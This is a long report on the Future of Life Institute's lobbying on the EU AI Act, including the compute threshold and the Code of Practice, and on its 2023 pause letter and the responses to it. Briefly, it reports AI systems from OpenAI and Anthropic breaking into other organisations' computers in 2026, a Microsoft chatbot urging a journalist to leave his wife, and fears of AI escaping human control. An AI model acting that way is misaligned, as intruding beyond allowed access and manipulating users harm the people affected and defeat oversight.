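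European business leaders worried about falling behind. *Open Letter EU AI Act*, which about 150 companies supported, asked for "proportionate, forward looking legislation" and predicted a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States. Brakel and Uuk (2023) replied for FLI in *FLI Position Paper* that investment in computing power, data and talent would decide Europe's future in AI, not regulation. Both investment and regulation can matter, and neither side had much evidence about a law that nobody had yet tried.

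### France, Germany and Italy

By October 2023 the trilogue negotiators were discussing duties that would increase with a model's abilities. The next month, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. They wanted codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, and the whole Act was in danger.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed the American technology giants, but France and Germany also had their own companies to protect. Mistral, a French start-up founded in May 2023, had raised €105 million within four weeks. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, warned that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. The German start-up Aleph Alpha was also raising money to develop such models. Google and Microsoft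 had been lobbying on the subject for much longer, but a French minister could more easily defend a rule change that helped a French company.

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* criticized the three governments' plan, calling voluntary codes a weak substitute for regulation and warning that the law would become "a paper tiger".

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. The duties stayed binding, but they were light for most models. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral, which embarrassed those who had presented the start-up as Europe's alternative to American companies.

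### The final rules and the 10²⁵ threshold

The Act came into force in August 2024. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it works, give customers the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models can usually skip the first two.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

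Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

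| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |

The threshold is useful because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, so no company will exceed the threshold by accident.

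Compute is still a crude measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, used only a small part of its network for each token, and it did as well as Llama 3.1 405B or better on many standard tests with less than a tenth of the compute. The Commission can add such a model to the group or change the threshold, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not dangerous. American rules have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure.

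The next table shows how the American company's duties in the hiring example changed from one version to the next.

| Version | Duties of the model's developer |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None |
| Council draft, November 2021 | None (explicit exemption) |
| Council draft, May 2022 | Some high-risk requirements |
| Council position, December 2022 | High-risk requirements, with details to follow, unless the instructions rule out high-risk uses |
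| Parliament, June 2023 | Separate duties on risk, data, documentation and copyright |
| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation, information for customers and copyright; testing and risk reduction above the threshold |

The recruitment agency had the full set of high-risk duties in all six versions. FLI and ALLAI had argued that regulating developers would reduce the burden on small firms, but doing so only gave those firms better information. The agency would have lighter duties if it bought a finished hiring tool from a company that had already taken responsibility for it.

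### Who was lobbying whom

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including 10 for Google alone, while civil society had 12 and academics had 1. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings that year, two-thirds of them with industry and about a tenth with civil society. Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* repeats an earlier count of at least 565 meetings between members and business interests.

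The campaigners also obtained documents showing what Meta and Microsoft asked for. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions, laid out like the negotiators' working document. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft asked for rules covering only the most capable models, four days before the public learned that negotiators were considering a tier for such models.

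Counting meetings doesn't measure influence, though. Industry had most of the meetings in early 2023, and Parliament still adopted rules that industry disliked. Corporate Europe Observatory also announced defeat too early. Its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), published that February, concluded that the companies' campaign had "generated the desired results" because legislators had put off the hard questions. The Act still ended up with binding rules for the companies' models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) complained that general-purpose AI had largely escaped, which is true of most models but not of the largest.

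It was also suspicious of people who worried about human extinction. In its view, talk of existential risk gave technology companies access to politicians and distracted attention from harm that AI was already doing. FLI's record in Brussels does not fit this criticism well, because FLI opposed Google and Microsoft on most of the text. But a threshold that targets the most powerful models suited FLI's concerns and was also close to what Microsoft wanted by October 2023. The campaigners themselves relied on The Future Society for their account of the risks of advanced models, and FLI has funded that think tank's work on the Act.

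### How much credit does FLI deserve?

The French draft came out six months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release can't explain why the Council decided to regulate general-purpose AI. Somebody had already persuaded the governments. FLI had been making the case since August 2021 and had just sent Tegmark to Parliament. Kai Zenner, who advised Voss on the Act, told Politico that FLI's staff were pragmatic, had legal and technical expertise, and raised "a lot of good points", though they were sometimes too worried about technology. His praise is good evidence because Voss was a conservative who wanted to limit the rules.

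But FLI's draft articles can't show that legislators copied FLI. Their definition of a general-purpose system begins with the same phrase that *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms* attributes to the French delegation. Governments had been circulating drafts for months, so FLI probably took the wording from them. ALLAI had already published the argument about small firms, and Voss had suggested covering general-purpose systems in an early draft opinion.

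Some critics who disliked FLI's talk of extinction still added to the pressure for rules it supported. In April 2023 a group of researchers and organisations, including the AI Now Institute, called for the Act to cover general-purpose AI from development onwards. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, wanted legislators to regulate AI "rather than being distracted by hype".

ChatGPT probably influenced the legislation more than any organisation did. Without it, legislators might have kept the Council's plan to leave the details to the Commission. Benifei, Tudorache and their colleagues then refused to give up binding rules when three of the EU's largest governments demanded it. FLI could write to the negotiators but had no power to block a deal.

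The final text also shows the limits of FLI's influence:

| FLI's proposal in May 2022 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity rules for all general-purpose AI | Testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk |
| Assessment of foreseeable misuse | Assessment of systemic risks, for the same models |
| Safety information for customers | Technical information, with an exception for most open-source models |
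| Registration in an EU database | Developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
| Assessment by an outside body before sale | Not required |

FLI's help was most valuable in 2021 and early 2022, when few lobbyists outside the industry were working full-time on general-purpose AI. A small team could know the subject better than most of the officials it met. By late 2023 presidents and chief executives were involved, and FLI's three people in Brussels had much less influence.

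### The rules since August 2026

The duties on developers of new models began on 2 August 2025. The Act states them only briefly, so the Commission asked independent experts to draw up a Code of Practice explaining how to comply. Companies lobbied on the Code too. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Meyer (2025) found that some members of Parliament who had shaped the Act worried that the Commission would give in.

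FLI wanted the Code to require testing by qualified, independent outsiders, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). It largely succeeded. Under the final version, from July 2025, companies must use outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and find their own way to show that they do.

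The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make the models they released before August 2025 comply.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules on hiring until December 2027. For now, the American company in the example has duties that the Commission can enforce, and the recruitment agency does not, which is the reverse of what the Commission proposed in 2021.

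## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and was the argument sound?

In March 2023 FLI asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. FLI had good evidence that competition was making the companies hurry, but six months was far too short to reach the standard of safety FLI demanded. Many early signatories did not expect a pause and worried more about problems such as disinformation and job losses than about extinction.

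### From ChatGPT to the letter

According to Murray (2023), ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, two months after its release. In February, a Microsoft chatbot urged a technology journalist to leave his wife. GPT-4, released on 14 March, did much better than the original ChatGPT on professional exams. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or the computing power used to train it.

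FLI dated its letter 22 March. FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits that work on AI. The other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. FLI had sent it out under a press embargo, but somebody shared it on social media before the embargo ended. It became public on 28 or 29 March, depending on the account.

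### The demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for laboratories to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, with outsiders auditing whether developers followed them. Any system that met the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, FLI cited the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but the OECD asks only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk". An ordinary car arguably passes the OECD's test, since most people accept some road deaths, but it is much harder to argue that it is safe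 beyond a reasonable doubt.

Under the pause FLI asked for, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could stay on sale, and researchers could go on making existing systems more accurate and easier to understand. FLI also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, require audits, fund safety research and make companies liable for harm. It admitted that all this would take longer than six months.

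In April 2023, FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* expanded these ideas into seven recommendations. The most ambitious was that nobody should get access to large amounts of specialised computing power without first completing a risk assessment. Software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Developers of general-purpose AI would also be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

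### The signatures, real and false

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. FLI counted over 20,000 by mid-April and 27,565 on 5 May. The total had passed 30,000 by September, according to FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signatories, gives a total of over 50,000 in less than two months, which may include names that FLI had not yet checked.

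Bengio, Russell and Musk signed, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who both won Nobel prizes the following year, also signed. Selman, who had told a reporter in 2015 that an AI takeover was not much of a worry, signed too. Krakovna was one of at least three DeepMind researchers on the list.

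The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). The letter he did sign was a single sentence that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it did not call for a pause.

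Altman briefly appeared to have signed FLI's letter too, which would have meant asking his own company to stop. Pirate Wires' *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* found his name near the top of an early version, with those of Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule. Aguirre confirmed that the signatures of Altman and Gates were fake. Other fake signatures included those of LeCun, who publicly disagreed with the letter, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some real signatories also backed away from parts of the letter.

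FLI blamed the early leak, which had let people add names maliciously before it was ready. But the leak would have done little harm if FLI had checked names before displaying them. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reports that the Guardian made the same criticism. FLI had checked the signatures on its weapons letter eight years earlier, so it should have known that a famous cause attracts pranksters. It introduced better checks within days, but the press had already reported the fake names.

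### The argument in four steps

FLI didn't set out its case formally, but it depends on four premises:

1. AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 could do severe harm.
2. Competition prevents the laboratories from being careful enough.
3. The laboratories or governments could actually stop the largest training runs.
4. People would use the six months well enough to make later development much safer.

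A pause would also delay any benefits of better AI, so someone could accept the first two premises and still oppose the letter.

### Are the risks severe?

FLI asked readers whether they wanted machines to flood the media with propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, replace humanity, or escape its control. The first two were already partly happening or easy to imagine. For the last two, FLI mostly cited books and papers by people who had worried about AI for years, including Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark himself.

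In its April brief, FLI also cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers. Nearly half of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, but the median answer was 5%, and only about one in six of the researchers invited had replied. AI Impacts, which had received one of FLI's 2015 grants, ran the survey. The results show that the fear was common in the field, which is a reason to take it seriously, but nobody has a track record of predicting this sort of event.

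The best-known objection came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models. They warned in it that such models absorb the prejudices in their training text, and that people mistake fluent writing for understanding. FLI listed the paper first among its evidence that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" are dangerous. The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) reported the complaint that FLI had misrepresented the paper. The complaint was fair, because the four believed that talk of human-like intelligence was part of the problem.

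They published a reply through DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. In their view, FLI was distracting people with imaginary digital minds while companies exploited workers, took other people's data, spread synthetic media and concentrated power. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also objected that FLI talked about society "adapting" to AI, as if nobody could choose a different technology.

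The four overstated their case in claiming that FLI had addressed none of these harms. FLI had asked about propaganda, called for ways to label machine-made content, and objected to "unelected tech leaders" making decisions about AI. But it did not mention the people who label training data for low pay, or the artists whose work the companies had used.

A pause on new models would also have done little for those people. If a chatbot accuses a real person of an invented crime, stopping work on the next version leaves the old one on sale. FLI replied that people can work on present and future harms at the same time, and pointed to its support for the EU AI Act. That argument holds for laws on auditing and liability, which would help with both, but less well for newspaper coverage, which was mostly about Musk and the possible end of civilisation.

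The dispute matters less for the first premise than it may seem, because "Stochastic Parrots" also warned that bigger models could do serious harm. Its subtitle asked whether language models could be too big. Its authors disagreed with FLI about what the harm was and who was to blame for it. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted the danger more generally. Its *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) suggested that people should above all pause their dystopian thinking.

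### Does competition make laboratories careless?

FLI's strongest premise was that AI companies were in a race. When Microsoft launched its chatbot in February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "a race starts today". Struckman and Kupiec recount that Google declared a "code red" and created a faster review process for AI products. FLI also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get an independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of computing power. FLI replied, "That point is now." Because OpenAI had already accepted the principle, it could dispute only the timing.

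FLI believed that the laboratories would like to pause but were afraid to do it alone. Suppose there are two equally advanced laboratories, and the table shows how well one of them does, on an invented scale:

| | Rival pauses | Rival keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory pauses | 3 | 0 |
| This laboratory keeps training | 4 | 1 |

Each laboratory gains a point by training, whatever its rival does, so both train and score 1, though both would score 3 if they paused together. This is why FLI insisted on a public pause that everyone could verify. A promise from one laboratory would have achieved little and might only have helped its rival.

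But the laboratories were not equally advanced. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that the demand was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would let other companies catch up, including some whose employees had signed the letter. FLI's figures support him. An estimate in its April brief is that OpenAI used about eight times as much computing power for GPT-4 as Google used for the next-largest model. Google could therefore have increased its training runs eightfold before reaching the limit, while OpenAI would have had to stop immediately. OpenAI might have preferred a race it was winning to a joint pause, in which case a promise from its rivals to pause would not have been enough to persuade it.

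By FLI's reasoning, catching up to GPT-4 was not dangerous in itself, since GPT-4 already existed. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, close rivals skimp more on safety, so a pause that let everyone catch up could have made them more reckless in the next stage of the race. FLI was relying on the new safety protocols to prevent that.

Later events suggest that the companies felt some of the pressure FLI described. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 statement by laboratory employees about pacing AI development.

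### Could anyone have enforced a pause?

Mitchell told reporters it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI answered that training compute is a good proxy for a system's power and that a pause could cover every training run above some threshold.

A compute threshold works in principle, and the EU and the US government both adopted one later. It did not work for the letter as written, because OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, and FLI had to rely on an estimate by Epoch, a research group. Google could not have known exactly where the limit was. FLI could have fixed this by stating a specific amount of compute.

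FLI also argued that large training runs are hard to hide. These runs need thousands of specialised chips running for months, and only a few companies make those chips. Regulators can count chips more easily than they can track data or ideas. But in March 2023 no government was counting them for this purpose. An immediate pause would have depended on rival companies trusting one another or letting inspectors into their data centres. A government moratorium would have needed new laws in most countries, and the EU AI Act took more than three years to go from first draft to law.

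FLI cited human cloning, changes to the human germline (the genes people pass on to their children), gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents. Eugenics is a strange example because, as the "Stochastic Parrots" authors pointed out, its effects were never just "potentially catastrophic". Governments sterilised and killed people in its name. The most useful example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more deadly, because some of it was actually paused. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some of these experiments while it wrote new rules for reviewing them.

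In its FAQs, FLI cited the biologists' pause before the 1975 Asilomar meeting as a precedent, but most of those biologists needed government grants. American officials could likewise end a gain-of-function project by refusing to fund it. They could not stop OpenAI or Google this way, since both had private money and expected to make much more.

Opponents of the pause worried that China might take the lead if American laboratories paused and Chinese ones did not. FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody would benefit from building a system they couldn't control. One signatory, Yi Zeng, worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but no major Chinese company had offered to stop.

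The first part of FLI's reply was reasonable in 2023, when Chinese language models were clearly behind and the United States had restricted exports of the best chips. If a Chinese laboratory was 18 months behind, a six-month American pause would have left it a year behind. But FLI had asked for "at least" six months, and by April it was describing a pause that would last until the laboratories had protocols to ensure safety. If that took three years, the reply would no longer hold. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thought even decades might not be enough to prepare. In *We're Not Ready* he wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him, but he was less sure about a pause that only some developers observed.

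### Would six months have helped?

Yudkowsky, of MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed. But he thought FLI had understated the danger by writing about "human-competitive" AI. He was worried about AI smarter than people, which a laboratory might build without realizing it.

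Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, pointed out that researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Thirty years is 60 times the six-month minimum FLI asked for. He also expected no second chance, because he thought a failed first attempt would kill everyone.

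He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for armies. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and keep lowering the limit on training compute as algorithms improved. He thought they should be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this. One wrote that the plan might make sense if disaster were 99% certain, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third replied that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. China does, so the Israeli raids are weak evidence of what would happen if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre.

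Most AI researchers do not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but his criticism of the timetable does not depend on it. FLI wrote that people should develop powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and nobody expected to have that confidence by the autumn. That principle implied a pause with no fixed end, which FLI did not openly ask for.

Other critics thought a pause could make things worse. Chip factories would keep producing during the pause, and programmers would keep finding better methods. When it ended, the laboratories could use the new chips and methods all at once and make a bigger jump than usual, with less time to study the models in between. A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, quoted a version of this worry, in which powerful AI comes later but the most critical period is shorter.

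The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year, roughly the rate before 2023. After a pause of t years, the jump could be as large as 4 to the power of t:

| Length of pause | Largest jump in training compute |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 3 years | 64 times |

According to the estimate in FLI's brief, OpenAI used about 71 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. A three-year pause could therefore end with a jump in compute almost as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. After a six-month pause, compute would double. Both figures are upper limits, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. The objection is weak against the pause FLI proposed and much stronger against a long one, unless governments raised the limit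 gradually at the end or never lifted it.

Belrose also doubted that safety research needed extra time. In an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum's September 2023 *Debate series* on pausing AI, she argued that researchers had made great progress by working with powerful models. One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. She argued that safety researchers had no comparable system to experiment on before GPT-3 came out in 2020, and that this made their work worse.

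That is a good reason to let safety researchers keep using advanced models, but FLI hadn't proposed stopping them. Outsiders had known about GPT-4 for only two weeks when the letter came out, and could have spent the six-month pause studying it. They would have needed OpenAI's help, though, because OpenAI had not released the model itself. The letter did not require laboratories to give researchers that access.

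The objections make it hard to find a good length for a pause. Six months would have given China little chance to catch up and caused only a small jump in AI capabilities afterwards, but it was too short to solve the problem FLI described. A pause of several years might have done some good, but only if China joined in and governments controlled how it ended. FLI's best defence was that a short pause could win time and political support for longer-term rules, which is a more modest claim than most readers would have taken from the letter.

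### Musk's signature

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018, had a financial interest in slowing it down. Nevada company records, which journalists found in April, show that he had set up a company called X.AI on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter. He announced it in July as xAI and said he wanted to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction, according to Fortune (2023).

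A pause would have barely affected Elon Musk's xAI. It had no model yet, so it could have hired engineers, bought chips and trained its first systems without getting near the letter's limit. A pause would also have barely affected Stability AI, whose chief executive, Emad Mostaque, joined Musk in signing a letter that asked their strongest competitor to wait.

Musk was also an important donor to FLI. His foundation gave it about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Buterin donated cryptocurrency worth far more that year, but Musk's gift made up most of the rest of what FLI received. Mitchell complained that the letter promoted a view of AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI".

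There is no evidence that Musk influenced the text, and FLI says that he, like most signatories, first saw it when it was finished. He had also been warning about AI since at least 2014, long before he had a rival company to protect. He may have been sincere about the danger and still pleased to see OpenAI delayed. His involvement doesn't affect whether FLI's arguments were sound, but his name made it easy for opponents to dismiss the letter as a commercial trick.

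### Why people signed

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, wrote a course paper for which they asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 people, and the others filled in a form.

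Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes FLI warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons. One signatory admitted to not having read the whole letter.

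Some signed anyway because they hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Others wanted to alert regulators, or to show the public that people inside the field were worried. Vardi valued the letter as a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

The signatories also had many worries of their own. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, compared the companies to an engineer who builds a new kind of bridge and lets the public test it. Others mentioned convincing falsehoods, fraud with cloned voices, lost jobs, and the power of a few large companies. Several of these were the present-day harms that the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had accused FLI of ignoring. A few signatories shared FLI's main fear. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough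 not to build more powerful systems.

The study is small, and nobody has reviewed it formally. About three-quarters of the people the students contacted did not take part, and those who did may have been unusually keen to explain their disagreements with FLI. The students give few exact counts, so "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly everyone. They also chose early signatories, many of them professors, whose motives may have differed from those of the thousands who signed later.

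Even so, the interviews show which parts of FLI's argument the signatures supported. All the interviewees thought companies were developing AI too fast, which fits FLI's second premise, but they were divided about extinction. Hardly any expected the laboratories to stop, and the letter indeed had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

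## What did the pause letter change?

No laboratory is known to have stopped training because FLI asked it to. OpenAI and Anthropic did halt some training in 2026, after their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. The letter probably made it easier for politicians and researchers to discuss slowing AI down, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had the same effect at the same time. FLI later called for a ban on superintelligence, and found allies among unions, religious groups and politicians of both American parties.

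### What the laboratories did

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave one of the first responses to the letter in a podcast interview on 31 March 2023. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the interviewer asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. Pichai asked in reply what that would mean if other companies carried on, and said nobody could pause effectively "without getting governments involved". FLI had described the problem in much the same way, but Pichai was explaining why he would not commit to a pause. Microsoft declined to comment.

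Altman answered two weeks later, by video to an audience at MIT. He said that an early version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that OpenAI would not start for some time. He agreed that safety standards had to rise as AI became more capable, but Gizmodo quoted him as saying that the letter wasn't "the optimal way to address it". The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that he told a Senate hearing in May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, and said in June that the model was still a long way off.

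OpenAI therefore seems to have done roughly what FLI wanted, at least with its next big model. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter and often criticises language models, found this ironic. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, he guessed that early tests had disappointed OpenAI and that it didn't want to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that would fall short. Altman gave no sign that the letter had affected his schedule.

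Google is the clearest example of a company that went ahead. When it launched its PaLM 2 model in May 2023, it was already training a successor, Gemini (Google, 2023). The research group Epoch later estimated that Google used more than twice as much computing power to train the largest version of Gemini as OpenAI used for GPT-4. If so, Google spent at least part of the six months on a training run that FLI wanted to prevent.

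Gizmodo (2023) compared the pause to a starting gun. By the autumn, Musk had launched xAI, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would be able to speak and recognise images. Meta was reportedly preparing a model to match GPT-4. FLI's pause would have allowed most of this, but the investments later helped pay for larger training runs.

Tegmark told Semafor in September that he had never expected an immediate pause. In Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, he says his main goal was to make people feel safe asking whether to slow down, without being branded Luddites. Musk hadn't expected anyone to agree to a pause either, according to a June report, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023). Nor had most of the early signatories whom the MIT students interviewed.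 These accounts are consistent with Tegmark's, although he gave his after the pause had failed to happen, when it was convenient to name a different goal.

### Public opinion

In polls, most Americans supported a pause. YouGov polls in April 2023 found that between 58% and 69% of adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on the question. Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to effective altruism, asked a question that described the disagreement over the letter. It estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause and 25% would oppose one. The gap between the polls suggests that many people had no firm opinion.

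These polls cannot show whether the letter changed anyone's mind, because nobody had asked about a pause before it came out. The Pew Research Center has a better measure, because it regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 38% in December 2022, almost the same as the year before, and had risen to 52% by August 2023.

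A rise of 14 percentage points in eight months is large, and the letter and GPT-4 both came out in the middle of that period. ChatGPT was less than three weeks old when Pew did the first survey. Millions of people tried a chatbot over the following months, which probably affected them more than a letter most of them never read. The letter may have given them a way to describe their unease and something to demand, but Pew's figures don't show how much of the rise came from the letter and how much from chatbots.

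FLI has since commissioned polls of its own. In its *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements on 19 and 20 February. Eighty per cent wanted humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and 10% wanted fast, lightly regulated AI. Voters who wanted fast development with moderate regulation had no obvious option. The result is good evidence that few Americans want AI companies left alone, but weaker evidence of how much regulation they would accept.

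### Scientists, executives and a summit

On 30 May 2023, two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman signed. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. Signing it was much easier for them than signing FLI's letter, because agreeing that a risk deserves attention doesn't commit a company to doing anything.

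FLI can claim some credit for the atmosphere in which they signed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. But the most influential new voice that spring was Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in early May to speak freely about the dangers. He hadn't signed FLI's letter, and he said he had changed his mind because recent language models were so capable.

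The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament had responded to the letter by asking President Biden and the head of the European Commission to convene a summit, but the letter has no documented link to Britain's decision to hold one. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the British summit in June, two weeks after meeting the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. That month he also chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed FLI's letter, to run a new government taskforce on advanced AI. Hogarth had written a long newspaper essay on slowing down AI, so his signature may not have affected the choice. It evidently didn't disqualify him, which gives some support to Tegmark's claim that the letter made the subject respectable.

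Aguirre told Axios in September that the British process was now the best chance of "slowing down" AI, and that China had to play a leading role. China attended the British summit and joined the United States, the EU and 26 other countries in a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models, but governments did not agree to slow AI development.

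### Laws and hearings

In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute said that since the letter, the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. These events did follow the letter, but FLI offered no evidence that the letter had caused them.

The European evidence is the strongest, because the 12 members of Parliament mentioned the letter. They agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, while distancing themselves from FLI's more alarmist claims. But the 12 included Tudorache and Benifei, who had proposed their rules for systems like ChatGPT before the letter came out. At most, the letter helped the two men win support for those rules.

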